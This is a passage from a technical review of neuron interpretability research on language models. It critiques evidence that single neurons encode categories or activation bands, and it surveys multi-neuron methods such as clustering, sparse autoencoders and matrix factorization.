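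The results for the 614 neurons show how much of this strength comes from averaging. If closeness rises steadily with rank, by 0.027 between the ten weakest and the ten strongest tokens, the reported effect size implies that individual tokens scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of about 0.063. In a single neuron, this gives a Kendall correlation of about 0.09, so activation and closeness put only 54 or 55 percent of token pairs in the same order. Averaging over 612 independent neurons shrinks the scatter to about 0.0026 and raises the correlation to about 0.82, in the middle of the reported range. A weak relationship in each neuron would therefore be enough to produce the high correlations.

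Another analysis has a similar problem. For 463 neurons with exactly four clusters, Pichat and colleagues averaged closeness to each cluster at each rank and applied principal component analysis, which finds a few combined variables that capture most of the variation. One component captured 93.5 percent of the variation because the four averages rose together. They interpret this as strong tokens belonging to several sub-categories at once. But the averages would also rise together if each strong token were close to only one cluster, and that cluster varied from token to token and neuron to neuron. Plots for several single neurons show a similar pattern, but Pichat and colleagues don't report how many neurons show it.

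### What a weighted sum implies by itself

Pichat and colleagues describe a neuron's ultimate prototype as an imaginary token that maximizes the neuron's weighted sum. If all inputs have the same length, the sum is largest for an input that points in the same direction as the neuron's weight vector w. Inputs close to this direction must also be fairly close to each other, whatever w represents.

The amount of similarity is easy to calculate. Let u and v be two inputs of length 1, and let p and q be their cosines with w. Each input has one part along w and another at right angles to it:

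u = p · ŵ + √(1 − p²) · r

v = q · ŵ + √(1 − q²) · s

Here ŵ is w rescaled to length 1, and r and s are vectors of length 1 at right angles to w. The cosine of the two inputs is then

cos(u, v) = pq + √(1 − p²) · √(1 − q²) · (r · s)

The neuron's activation depends only on p or q, so equal positive activations imply p = q but do not determine r or s. If r and s point in random directions, their dot product averages 0 and the expected cosine is pq. The cosine is lowest when r and s point in opposite directions.

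| p | q | Expected cosine | Lowest possible cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | −0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

Two inputs with the same moderate activation can have almost any similarity, and may even point in nearly opposite directions. When both activations are 0.8, even the least similar pair has a positive cosine. The level of activation therefore matters much more than a small difference between the two activations. Changing them from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6 lowers the expected cosine by only 0.01. This fits the results for neighbouring tokens, where higher activations came with more similarity but equal activations did not.

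The derivation doesn't require w to represent a category, so it also applies to a neuron with random weights. But the effect could be tiny. If inputs were spread evenly over all directions in 1,600 dimensions, their cosines with a random w would have a standard deviation of 0.025. The 100 highest cosines among GPT-2 XL's 50,257 tokens would range from about 0.07 to 0.1. The expected cosine between neighbouring tokens would rise by about 0.003 from the weakest 21 pairs to the strongest 21. Pichat and colleagues measured a rise of 0.053 in layer 0.

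The effect could be larger because real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, so tokens with a high weighted sum are likely to share other components too. If the inputs varied as if they had only about 90 dimensions, the same calculation would give a rise of about 0.05. Training could also enlarge the effect by bringing w closer to some tokens than a random direction would be. An increase in the typical cosine with w from 0.30 to 0.38 would also give a rise of about 0.05, since 0.38² − 0.30² = 0.054. Geometry might therefore explain nearly all of the observed rise or very little of it, depending on quantities that Pichat and colleagues don't report.

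The two explanations can also both be true. Suppose w is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "weapons" and one for "utensils". A token that points exactly along one of them has a cosine of 0.71 with w, and only a token with a positive component along both can have a higher one. Pichat and colleagues' account is then a special case of the geometric one, in which the directions come from particular preceding neurons.

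### Where the derivation may fail

Assuming equal length is fairly safe, because GPT-2 normalizes x before it reaches the feed-forward neurons, which gives all inputs nearly the same length. GPT-2 then scales each dimension, but this scaling can be treated as part of w.

A bigger problem is that the derivation is about the inputs that reach the neuron, while Pichat and colleagues measured cosines between input embeddings. Position and attention alter the embedding before it reaches layer 0's neurons, and in layer 1 the input also includes the output of layer 0. Two tokens that occur in similar contexts could have similar inputs even if their embeddings are further apart. The embeddings may therefore converge less than the inputs do. Using mean activations complicates the comparison further, because each token then has many inputs instead of one.

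The remaining parts of the inputs are not random either. If a neuron responds to both birds and days of the week, the vectors for two birds are much more similar than pq predicts, while the vectors for a bird and a day may be less similar. The formula gives a first estimate of similarity, which measurements on the real inputs have to replace.

### Random weights and removed neurons

The most direct test is to repeat the analysis of neighbouring tokens with random weights in place of a neuron's own. The rest of the model should stay as it is, so that the inputs are realistic:

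1. Run a large collection of texts through GPT-2 XL and record the inputs that reach the feed-forward neurons of layer 1.
2. Draw a random weight vector of the same length as a real neuron's, and choose the bias so that the artificial neuron is active about as often.
3. Compute the mean activation of every token and take the 100 highest.
4. Compare the mean cosine of the weakest 21 neighbouring pairs with that of the strongest 21.
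5. Repeat this for several thousand random vectors.

If the average rise were close to the 0.066 in real layer-1 neurons, sub-categories would not be needed to explain the rise in those neurons. If it were close to zero, something about the trained weights must be responsible, though not necessarily sub-categories from preceding neurons. A second version could use random vectors that tend toward the same directions as the layer's real weights do on average. This would separate the effect of that shared tendency from the effect of a neuron's particular combination of weights.

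One could also run the cluster test on the same artificial neurons. Each would have ten preceding neurons most strongly connected to it, because some connections are always stronger than others. If the tokens that activate it most strongly were also closer to the resulting clusters, then the difference between 0.399 and 0.427 would not show that training had built the category from these parts.

One could test whether the sub-categories cause the convergence by holding a neuron's ten most strongly connected predecessors at their average activation, running the texts again, and selecting new core tokens. Some tokens are bound to lose activation, because part of their sum no longer varies with the token, but the new core tokens may still become more similar as activation rises. If the sub-categories produce this convergence, it should shrink more than it does when ten equally active random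 layer-0 neurons are held at their averages instead. If the geometric explanation is right, the convergence should stay about the same.

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) describes a similar comparison on a far larger scale. The experiment silenced 40,000 to 53,000 neurons at a time, about 4 percent of a model's total, to remove an abstract pattern such as a tipping point. The model then named the wrong pattern but still recognized the topic of the text. Silencing the topic's neurons had the reverse effect, and silencing a random set with at least as many neurons in every layer changed neither answer. Testing in both directions would be useful for sub-categories too. Removing the weapons neuron should lower the activation of "grenade" but not "spatula", and removing the utensils neuron should lower the activation of "spatula" but not "grenade".

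Ten neurons may be too few for a visible effect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that interventions on single neurons in GPT-2 XL had little or no causal effect for the concepts in the neurons' descriptions. However, that experiment tested the model's use of a concept, and a layer-1 neuron's activation should be more sensitive to changes in the layer just before it.

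Layer 0 already provides some evidence, because no feed-forward neurons come before it and similarity still rises there by 0.053, compared with 0.066 in layer 1. If whatever causes the rise in layer 0 has the same effect in layer 1, preceding neurons account for only the remaining 0.013. Pichat and colleagues could reply that the embedding dimensions serve as sub-categories in layer 0. But then a sub-category is just a direction in the neuron's input, and their account becomes hard to distinguish from the geometric one.

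## The view that one neuron keeps several categories apart

A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several categories, could still be interpretable if there were a way to tell the categories apart. This would be simplest if each category had its own activation band, a continuous interval of activation values. For example, a neuron might activate between 1.5 and 2.5 for days of the week and between 2.5 and 3.5 for birds. Tokens with similar activations would then have similar meanings.

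The categories could also be separate in a way that the activation doesn't show. Two texts may produce the same activation for different reasons, and someone may be able to tell which reason applies by looking at the texts or the neuron's weights. That would help explain the neuron, but its activations alone would still not show which category a token belongs to.

### Activation bands for labelled texts

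The main evidence for bands comes from Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They used five datasets of labelled texts. Two contain film reviews labelled by sentiment. The others are Emotions (short messages labelled by emotion), AG-News (news reports on world affairs, sports, business or technology) and DBPedia-14 (encyclopedia entries of 14 kinds). They tested BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 after extra training on such labels, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model from Meta, with only a few labelled examples in its prompt.

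They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the vector that each layer passes to the next, not a feed-forward neuron. This vector contains the token's embedding and the output of the attention blocks as well as the feed-forward output. For each text, they recorded every coordinate only at the position from which the model predicts the label.

For most coordinates, the values for texts with the same label followed a roughly normal (Gaussian) distribution. In Llama, the average kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, was between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. More than 91 percent of the coordinates stayed within 10 percentage points of a normal curve. This shape is expected because each coordinate is a sum of many contributions, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution.

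Whether the labels have separate bands depends on how much their distributions overlap. Haider and colleagues measured that overlap for every pair of labels, using the area under the ROC curve. The table shows the share of comparisons with little overlap and the share with a lot.

| Model | Dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56.1% | 11.8% |
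| BERT | AG-News | 52.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 66.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 22.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 26.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |
| Llama | AG-News | 17.9% | 28.1% |

Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as minimal, which is accurate for BERT on DBPedia-14 but not for Llama on Emotions. Their plots suggest that labels separate better in the coordinates with the largest activations, but the separation varies among these coordinates. In GPT-2, one of them partly separates the four AG-News labels, while in another the four curves coincide.

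The separation is clearest in the models that had extra training on the labels. That training rewards a model for making texts with different labels easy to tell apart just before it gives its answer, which is where Haider and colleagues measured. Llama had no such training, but its figures may still overstate the separation because the researchers kept only texts that it had labelled correctly.

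They also examined where texts fall within a band. For one Llama coordinate, technology reports near the middle of the technology band were about computer chips. Those near the upper edge mentioned subscription plans and a stock exchange, and one near the lower edge was about mice that could run marathons. This is weak evidence, because the language model that identified these themes was given both the labels and the positions. The pattern also fits a gradual change of topic better than distinct bands.

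### How often overlapping bands mislead

Suppose a neuron's activations average 2 for days of the week and 3 for birds, and both have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The means are then d = (3 − 2)/0.5 = 2 standard deviations apart. If days and birds are equally common, the best rule is to guess "bird" above 2.5 and "day" below it. The share of wrong guesses is

error = Φ(−d/2) = Φ(−1) = 16%

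where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The error rises with more categories. With four equally common categories at 1, 2, 3 and 4, it reaches 24 percent, because the middle two overlap with a neighbor on each side. Unequal frequencies also make the activation less informative. If days are nine times as common as birds, the best threshold moves up to 3.05 and the error is 7 percent, compared with 10 percent for always guessing "day". The rule correctly classifies fewer than half of the birds.

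The area under the ROC curve in this example is 0.92. If an area of 1 counts as no overlap and 0.5 as complete overlap, the two categories overlap by 16 percent, which puts them in the lowest group of the table. For a pair at the upper limit of that group, with 25 percent overlap, the error would be 21 percent. Even when two categories overlap little, it can therefore be hard to tell them apart using a single activation.

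### Silencing a band

Haider and colleagues also tested whether the bands affect what the models predict. For each label, they selected the coordinates with the largest average activation, positive or negative, taking half of all coordinates in BERT and GPT-2 and 30 percent in Llama. They first set these coordinates to zero for every text. They then repeated the experiment but set a coordinate to zero only when its value fell within the label's band, defined as the mean plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. A perfectly selective intervention would make the model fail on the target label and leave the others unaffected.

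The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Target label, whole coordinate | Target label, band | Other labels, whole coordinate | Other labels, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
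| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Silencing only the band damaged the target label almost as much as zeroing the whole coordinate, and it damaged the other labels less, although the damage to Llama's other labels was still severe. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other labels. Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.0 to about 12 when whole coordinates were zeroed and to about 8 when only bands were silenced. Experiments with finer categories, such as pronouns, brackets and punctuation marks, gave similar results.

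So a coordinate's value carries some information about the label. But the experiment silenced hundreds of coordinates at once, and small differences in each can add up to a large one. In the example of days and birds, the birds' band runs from 1.75 to 4.25 and contains 69 percent of the days' activations. If all 384 silenced coordinates, half of GPT-2's 768, separated two labels only this well, a text with the other label would still keep about 119 of them, which might be enough for a correct prediction.

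The damage to the other texts could also be smaller because fewer of their activations are silenced. One could test this by silencing the same number of randomly chosen activations in those texts. If that did as little damage as silencing the band, the selectivity would not depend on which activations lie in the band.

It is also unclear how easily later layers could use separate bands. A feed-forward neuron's activation only scales a fixed vector, so if the activation is 2 for days and 3 for birds, the neuron adds the same vector for both, two-thirds as long for days. A later neuron with a high threshold can respond to birds alone. To respond to days alone, it would need another neuron to cancel the input when the activation is higher. A network can learn this, but it needs more neurons than if high activations marked a single category.

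### Clusters of similar tokens in GPT-2 XL

Studies by Pichat and colleagues provide evidence against this view. They use the term "intra-neuronal attention" for a neuron's ability to isolate a category within a range of activation values. In their work on this ability, the five clusters of core tokens differed significantly in activation in only a minority of neurons. The clusters came either from Ward's method, which keeps the embeddings within each cluster as similar as possible, or from GPT-4o.

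Overlap was measured as the number of core tokens with activations between the lowest and highest in a GPT-4o cluster, divided by the number of core tokens in that cluster. The ratio would be 1 if no tokens from other clusters fell in that range. The averages were between 4.9 and 5.1 in layer 0 and between 4.5 and 4.7 in layer 1.

A comparison with chance helps to interpret these numbers. If a cluster consists of m tokens drawn at random from N, its interval contains on average

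(N + 1)(m − 1)/(m + 1) + 1

tokens. For 20 tokens out of 100, this is 92.4, which gives a ratio of 4.6. The real clusters therefore overlap about as much as random ones would. If five clusters had normal distributions spaced like the days and birds, the ratio would be below 2, so the typical neuron in these layers does not have even moderately separate bands for its clusters.

The ratio is a crude measure because a single outlying token at each end can stretch a cluster's interval across nearly the whole range. It can rule out clearly separate bands but would miss small differences in average activation. The chi-squared tests were significant for nearly every cluster, but they add little because they compare the observed overlap with zero overlap.

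Pichat and colleagues also started from the activations. They divided each neuron's core tokens into quarters by activation and computed the mean cosine similarity of all token pairs within each quarter.

| Quarter of core tokens | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.349 | 0.375 |
| Second | 0.354 | 0.383 |
| Third | 0.364 | 0.396 |
| Strongest | 0.393 | 0.426 |

Only the strongest quarter stands out as more uniform, and only slightly. It also covers a wider range of activations, since activations are further apart near the top. If each category had its own band of activations, a wider range should contain more categories and be less uniform. The table therefore fits a slight rise in similarity with activation better than it fits separate bands.

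When a clustering algorithm set the bands, rather than a division into quarters, the averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 0 and from 0.44 to 0.50 in layer 1. There is reason for some caution about these higher averages because the groups can be very small. If the calculation included each token's cosine of 1 with itself, it would have inflated the averages, especially in the smallest groups.

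The quarters also help show how fast similarity falls as tokens move apart in the activation ranking, which the comparison of neighbours did not show. Two tokens in the same quarter are about nine places apart on average. Their mean cosine is 0.365 in layer 0 and 0.395 in layer 1, compared with 0.38 and 0.42 for immediate neighbours. The decline is small, and spelling variants could explain it. In layer 0, they would account for the decline if 3 percent of neighbouring pairs were two spellings of one word with a cosine of 0.9, and such pairs were rare further apart.

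### Why a category might be scattered across activations

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring*, give a reason to expect overlap between categories. In their account, a layer-1 neuron inherits sub-categories from layer-0 neurons, and a token usually has to activate several of those neurons to become a core token of the layer-1 neuron. Two tokens may have the same activation in one layer-0 neuron but differ in the others, so only one becomes a core token. The tokens that the layer-1 neuron takes from a layer-0 neuron therefore need not form a continuous band in that neuron's activation range.

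Their example is neuron 121 in layer 1, whose core tokens seem to relate to unverified assertions. One of the neurons that feed into it responds to legal terms, including "patent", "lawsuit", "defendant" and "allegations". Neuron 121 shares "allegations", "accusations" and "claims" with this legal neuron, but not "patent". If "patent" and "allegations" both had an activation of 2.0 in the legal neuron, no band of its activations could contain one without the other.

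The same can happen within neuron 121. A second preceding neuron responds to speculative claims, and some tokens, such as "allegedly", belong to both sub-categories. These tokens get contributions from both neurons, so they tend to have higher activations than tokens in only one sub-category, and each sub-category spreads over a range of activations. A weighted sum therefore doesn't automatically produce bands, but training could still produce them in some neurons.

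### Why the studies disagree

The two groups measured such different things that both results could be correct.

| | Haider and colleagues | Pichat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-2 XL |
| Layers | mainly the last but one | the first two |
| Neuron | coordinate of the vector between layers | feed-forward neuron |
| Activation | value at one position in one text | token's mean over many contexts |
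| Inputs | all texts with a given label | the 100 core tokens |
| Category | label of the whole text | cluster of similar tokens |

The difference in layers may explain much of the conflict. When Haider and colleagues plotted all 12 layers of their GPT-2 model, the labels overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6. The two groups' results therefore look much alike in the layers that Pichat and colleagues studied.

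An analysis of core tokens could miss a separate band for weaker activations, because core tokens are all near the top of the neuron's range. Averaging over contexts can also hide bands. If a word has two senses with activations of 1 and 3, its mean of 2 may lie in neither band. A feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 XL also has less room for bands than a coordinate does, because the GeLU compresses all negative totals into the interval between −0.17 and 0.

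One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take GPT-2 XL without extra training and record both feed-forward neurons and coordinates in an early, a middle and a late layer. They would label the texts by topic and individual words by category, using a source such as WordNet for the word categories. For each neuron and coordinate, they would set the activation bands on half of the data and use them to predict the categories in the other half. They would then compare the prediction error with the errors from shuffled labels and from a single threshold, which can only separate high activations from the rest.

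If activation bands separate categories better than a single threshold only in late layers, the difference in layers explains the conflicting results. If they do so only for coordinates, the disagreement is about what counts as a neuron. If they do so only for the topics of whole texts, it is about what counts as a category. If they never do, the bands in the earlier experiments probably came from training on the labels.

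### Several descriptions for one neuron

Other methods look for the separate categories in the texts that activate a neuron, so they don't require bands. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a neuron several descriptions instead of one. According to Haider and colleagues, PRISM collects the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, clusters them, and has a language model describe each cluster.

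PRISM then computes a description score, which measures how well a concept fits the neuron's activations compared with a control dataset. It also computes a polysemanticity score, which measures how different the neuron's descriptions are from each other and is high when their embeddings have low cosine similarity. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL received separate descriptions for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences or opinions, and for indefinite articles before nouns. The main finding of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* is that single neurons and features often respond to a wide variety of concepts. But a neuron can also get a high polysemanticity score because its descriptions are bad in different ways, so the two scores need to be read together.

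*NeuronScope* also aims to separate the meanings in a neuron's activating texts, although in practice it splits and groups descriptions of those texts:

1. GPT-4o writes several broad descriptions of the texts with the highest activations.
2. It splits these into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in comments".
3. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar embeddings, and the most central condition in each group becomes its description.
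4. GPT-4o rewrites each description up to five times, with eight candidates per round. Each time it keeps the version whose predicted activations correlate best with the real ones.

The evaluation covered the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model, for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The method found 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two. The rewriting in step 4 raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. The evaluation only compared versions with and without rewriting, so the scores don't show whether splitting the description helped.

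*NeuronScope* may also count too many meanings for a neuron. An earlier description of one Llama neuron listed American towns such as Corvallis, Auburn, Pullman and Stillwater, all of which have universities. *NeuronScope* gave this neuron three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns with notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is itself a university town, so the three descriptions cover one category at different levels of generality.

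The correlations are also hard to interpret, because they can depend on how many meanings a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds equally to K rare meanings, and a description predicts one of them perfectly and ignores the rest. If the test covers all the neuron's activations, the correlation is about 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two meanings and 0.45 for five. A perfect description of one meaning can therefore get a mediocre score, and scores for neurons with different numbers of meanings are not directly comparable.

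### Splitting the weights

Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE, which finds the categories from a neuron's weights, without using texts that activate the neuron. They call the directions it finds in the weights "vocabulary channels".

To find a channel, ROTATE multiplies a candidate direction v by the matrix U, which the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each vocabulary token. The result, z = vU, shows which tokens the direction favours. ROTATE looks for a z with high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens have extreme scores and most have ordinary ones. For example, suppose a direction gives the same high score to ten tokens for birds and ten tokens for days of the week, and 0 to the rest of a 1,000-token vocabulary. The kurtosis is 48, but it would be 98 if the direction favoured only the bird tokens, so a search for high kurtosis would tend to separate the two groups.

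Some directions have high kurtosis but nothing to do with the neuron, so the search also has to stay close to the neuron's weights w. ROTATE does this by minimizing

L = 1 − cos(w, v) − λ · log(1 + kurtosis(z))

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. After finding a channel, it excludes the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. There is some independent support for using kurtosis. Among weight vectors that earlier researchers had identified as representing a single concept, the median had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95 percent in OLMo-7B, another language model.

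Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, using 100 random neurons in each of two layers per model. They assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 most strongly activating inputs to the channel with which it had the largest dot product, then removed one channel at a time from the weights. Removing an input's own channel brought the activation close to 0, while removing a different one left it almost unchanged. This is the best evidence that the channels account for different parts of a neuron's behaviour. But the way inputs were assigned produces part of this contrast, because the channel with the largest dot product is also likely to be the one whose removal lowers the activation most. Repeating the test with random directions near w, and assigning inputs in the same way, would show how large that part is.

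A similar test on a neuron's output weights used a technique that has the model describe what a vector represents. Removing a channel reduced the share of that channel's tokens in the model's answers by 87 to 90 percent. Removing a different channel raised that share by 14 to 24 percent on average, with large variation between cases.

To check whether the channels cover most of what activates a neuron, they gave a language model an activating text and five descriptions, one from the matching channel and four from other neurons' channels. The model chose the right description 49 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. If it picked at random whenever it couldn't identify the right description, it identified the right one only 36 to 50 percent of the time. Because the wrong descriptions came from other neurons, the model could have succeeded even if all of a neuron's own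 channels had much the same meaning. Using the neuron's other channels as the wrong answers would test whether its categories are distinct.

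## The view that categories belong to groups of neurons

Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so most neurons must take part in several features. A category would then be a direction in the layer's activation space, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. Each neuron's activation would combine contributions from all the features present.

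Two neurons and three features are enough to show the effect. Suppose the bird feature activates only neuron 1, the machine feature activates only neuron 2, and the days-of-the-week feature activates both equally.

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| robin | 2 | 0 |
| penguin | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 2 |
| tractor | 0 | 2 |

"Robin" and "Tuesday" activate neuron 1 equally, but because of different features. The two neurons together distinguish all three features, because birds lie along the direction (1, 0), machines along (0, 1) and days along (1, 1). The distance from zero shows how strongly a token has the feature. For example, "penguin" lies in the same direction as "robin" but activates neuron 1 half as much.

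If features simply add up, the activation of neuron i is

a_i = s₁ · d₁ᵢ + s₂ · d₂ᵢ + s₃ · d₃ᵢ + …

where s₁ is the strength of the first feature and d₁ᵢ is its contribution to neuron i at a strength of 1. One neuron provides one equation with many unknown strengths. A whole layer provides thousands of equations, but if there are more features than neurons, there are still more unknowns than equations. The strengths can then be worked out only if few features are active at once. If an ambiguous "crane" activated both the bird and the machine feature, its activations would be (2, 2), the same as for "Tuesday".

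This view would explain why activation proximity in single neurons has little to do with meaning. It implies that evidence for categories should come from whole activation vectors.

### Clustering tokens by their vectors

One way to look for categories in whole vectors is to group tokens with similar vectors and check what the members of each group have in common. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, did this for about 210,000 occurrences of words in news articles. They left out grammatical words and kept only words that occurred two to ten times. For each occurrence, they recorded the output vector of each of BERT's 12 layers. As in the work of Haider and colleagues, the numbers in these vectors are coordinates, not activations of feed-forward neurons.

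Dalvi and colleagues used Ward's method, which starts with each occurrence in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of their clusters. They stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer, so a cluster contains 210 occurrences on average. Since no word occurs more than ten times, a cluster of that size contains at least 21 different words.

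Three annotators judged 243 of 279 clusters from the last layer (87 percent) to be meaningful. One cluster contained places in Germany. Others were finer than the usual labels. For example, decimal numbers used as percentages and those used for sums of money formed separate clusters. Because the vectors depend on context, clustering can also separate the uses of one word. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), which follows the same procedure, gives examples of clusters capturing different facets of "trump".

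The clusters matched existing categories much less often. Dalvi and colleagues counted a match if at least 90 percent of a cluster's tokens had the same label. In the last layer, 30 percent of clusters matched a part of speech, 23 percent a pattern of capital letters and only 3.9 percent a category from WordNet. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised the part-of-speech matches to 50 percent, so the original labels were partly too fine for the clusters. WordNet categories matched best in the embeddings and the lower layers.

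The 87 percent figure has no chance baseline. A cluster counted if its words shared any property, including spelling or grammar, and annotators might find such a property in some random groups too. Mixing random groups of similar words in with the real clusters would have shown how often this happens. Still, 152 of the 174 labels the annotators used were semantic, so the clusters reflect more than spelling.

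Dalvi and colleagues also estimated how many coordinates a classifier needs to recognize a category. The estimate was 19 for Muslim names and 74 for people in general. A narrow category may therefore involve fewer coordinates than a broad one, though the classifier had to distinguish the two categories from different alternatives.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares two tables of pairwise similarities, without requiring clusters. One table is calculated from the activation vectors and the other from an independent source such as human ratings. The correlation between the tables measures how closely similarity in the layer follows similarity in meaning.

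The example below reuses the invented activations of neurons A, B and C from the first section, where neuron A responded to both birds and units of time. The ratings are also invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Rated similarity | Cosine over all three neurons | Activation gap in neuron A |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin, penguin | 8 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| Tuesday, January | 7 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| robin, Tuesday | 1 | 0.59 | 0.0 |
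| penguin, Tuesday | 1 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| robin, January | 1 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| penguin, January | 1 | 0.47 | 0.2 |

The ratings have a rank correlation of 0.85 with the cosines and −0.35 with closeness in neuron A. The calculation is the same as the direct test for one neuron, except that it uses the similarity of whole vectors instead of the activation gap. It needs the same precautions, especially shuffling tokens rather than pairs.

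Clustering can find categories that nobody was looking for. Representational similarity analysis gives a single number for how well a layer follows a given measure of meaning, and it can compare layers or models with different numbers of neurons. Examining a single neuron offers neither advantage if its activations mix several features.

But neither method shows which neurons a category belongs to. Rotating all of a layer's vectors together would change every neuron's activations but not the distances or cosines between the vectors. So the clusters and the correlation would be the same whether each category had its own neuron or was spread over the whole layer.

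Classifiers can also extract information from whole vectors. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognize a passage's genre from Mistral-7B's average activations over it. The best F1 score was 0.98 for five kinds of text written by a version of Mistral, and 0.71 for eight kinds of web text. The classifiers did worse on a copy of the model with random weights, so training had made the genres easier to recognize. But a classifier can succeed by using small differences between genres, so passages of the same genre don't necessarily have similar vectors overall.

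### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to find the directions of features without labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) justify this method by arguing that superposition works only if features are sparse, so it may be possible to write each activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a shared set.

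For a vector a of activations, the autoencoder first computes

f = ReLU(W_enc · (a − b_pre) + b_enc)

where the matrix W_enc and the two biases are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The result f has one number for each feature, and usually there are many more features than neurons. The autoencoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results to get an approximation â of the original vector. In the classic version, training minimizes

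‖a − â‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalizes a poor approximation, and the second penalizes active features. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the numbers.

In the two-neuron example, the directions of length 1 are (1, 0) for birds, (0, 1) for machines and (0.71, 0.71) for days. The activations of "Tuesday", (2, 2), could come from birds and machines at a strength of 2 each or from days at a strength of 2.83. Training favours days because the strengths then add up to 2.83 instead of 4. The same preference gives the wrong answer for "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine but would be assigned to days.

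In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer. They decomposed its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which they considered better units of analysis than the neurons.

A comparison of features with neurons has to cover the whole activation range, because the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly often look more consistent than those that activate it less. A feature is the better unit only if the tokens that activate it weakly belong to the same category as those that activate it strongly. Even then, tokens that activate the feature to a similar degree may differ in meaning.

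Later assessments of sparse autoencoders have been less favourable. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, cite several studies in which features often did no better than other units when researchers intervened on them. They also cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A category that appears in one autoencoder but not in another may therefore come from the autoencoder's training rather than from the model. The features also depend on the autoencoder's size, since a single feature in a small one often corresponds to several in a larger one.

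Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, add that the approximation always leaves some of the activations unexplained. Both groups of critics propose alternatives, so they aren't neutral. But when Ye and colleagues compared feed-forward neurons with autoencoder features, they also found the neurons nearly as interpretable.

### Factoring activations into groups of neurons

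The alternative that Shafran and colleagues propose starts from the activations of feed-forward neurons and looks for groups that are active together. They arrange the activations in a table A with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ Z · Y

Each column of Z is a feature, written as a list of weights on the neurons. Each column of Y shows how strongly one token has each feature. The numbers in Y can't be negative, so features can only add to each other. The weights in Z can have either sign, which is why the method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization. It proceeds as follows:

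1. Fill Z and Y with random numbers.
2. Keep Y fixed and calculate the Z that brings Z · Y closest to A.
3. In each column of Z, keep the 1 percent of weights that are furthest from 0 and set the rest to 0. In a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves about 143 of 14,336 neurons per feature.
4. Keep Z fixed and multiply each number in Y by a factor that improves the approximation without making the number negative.
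5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the result stops improving.

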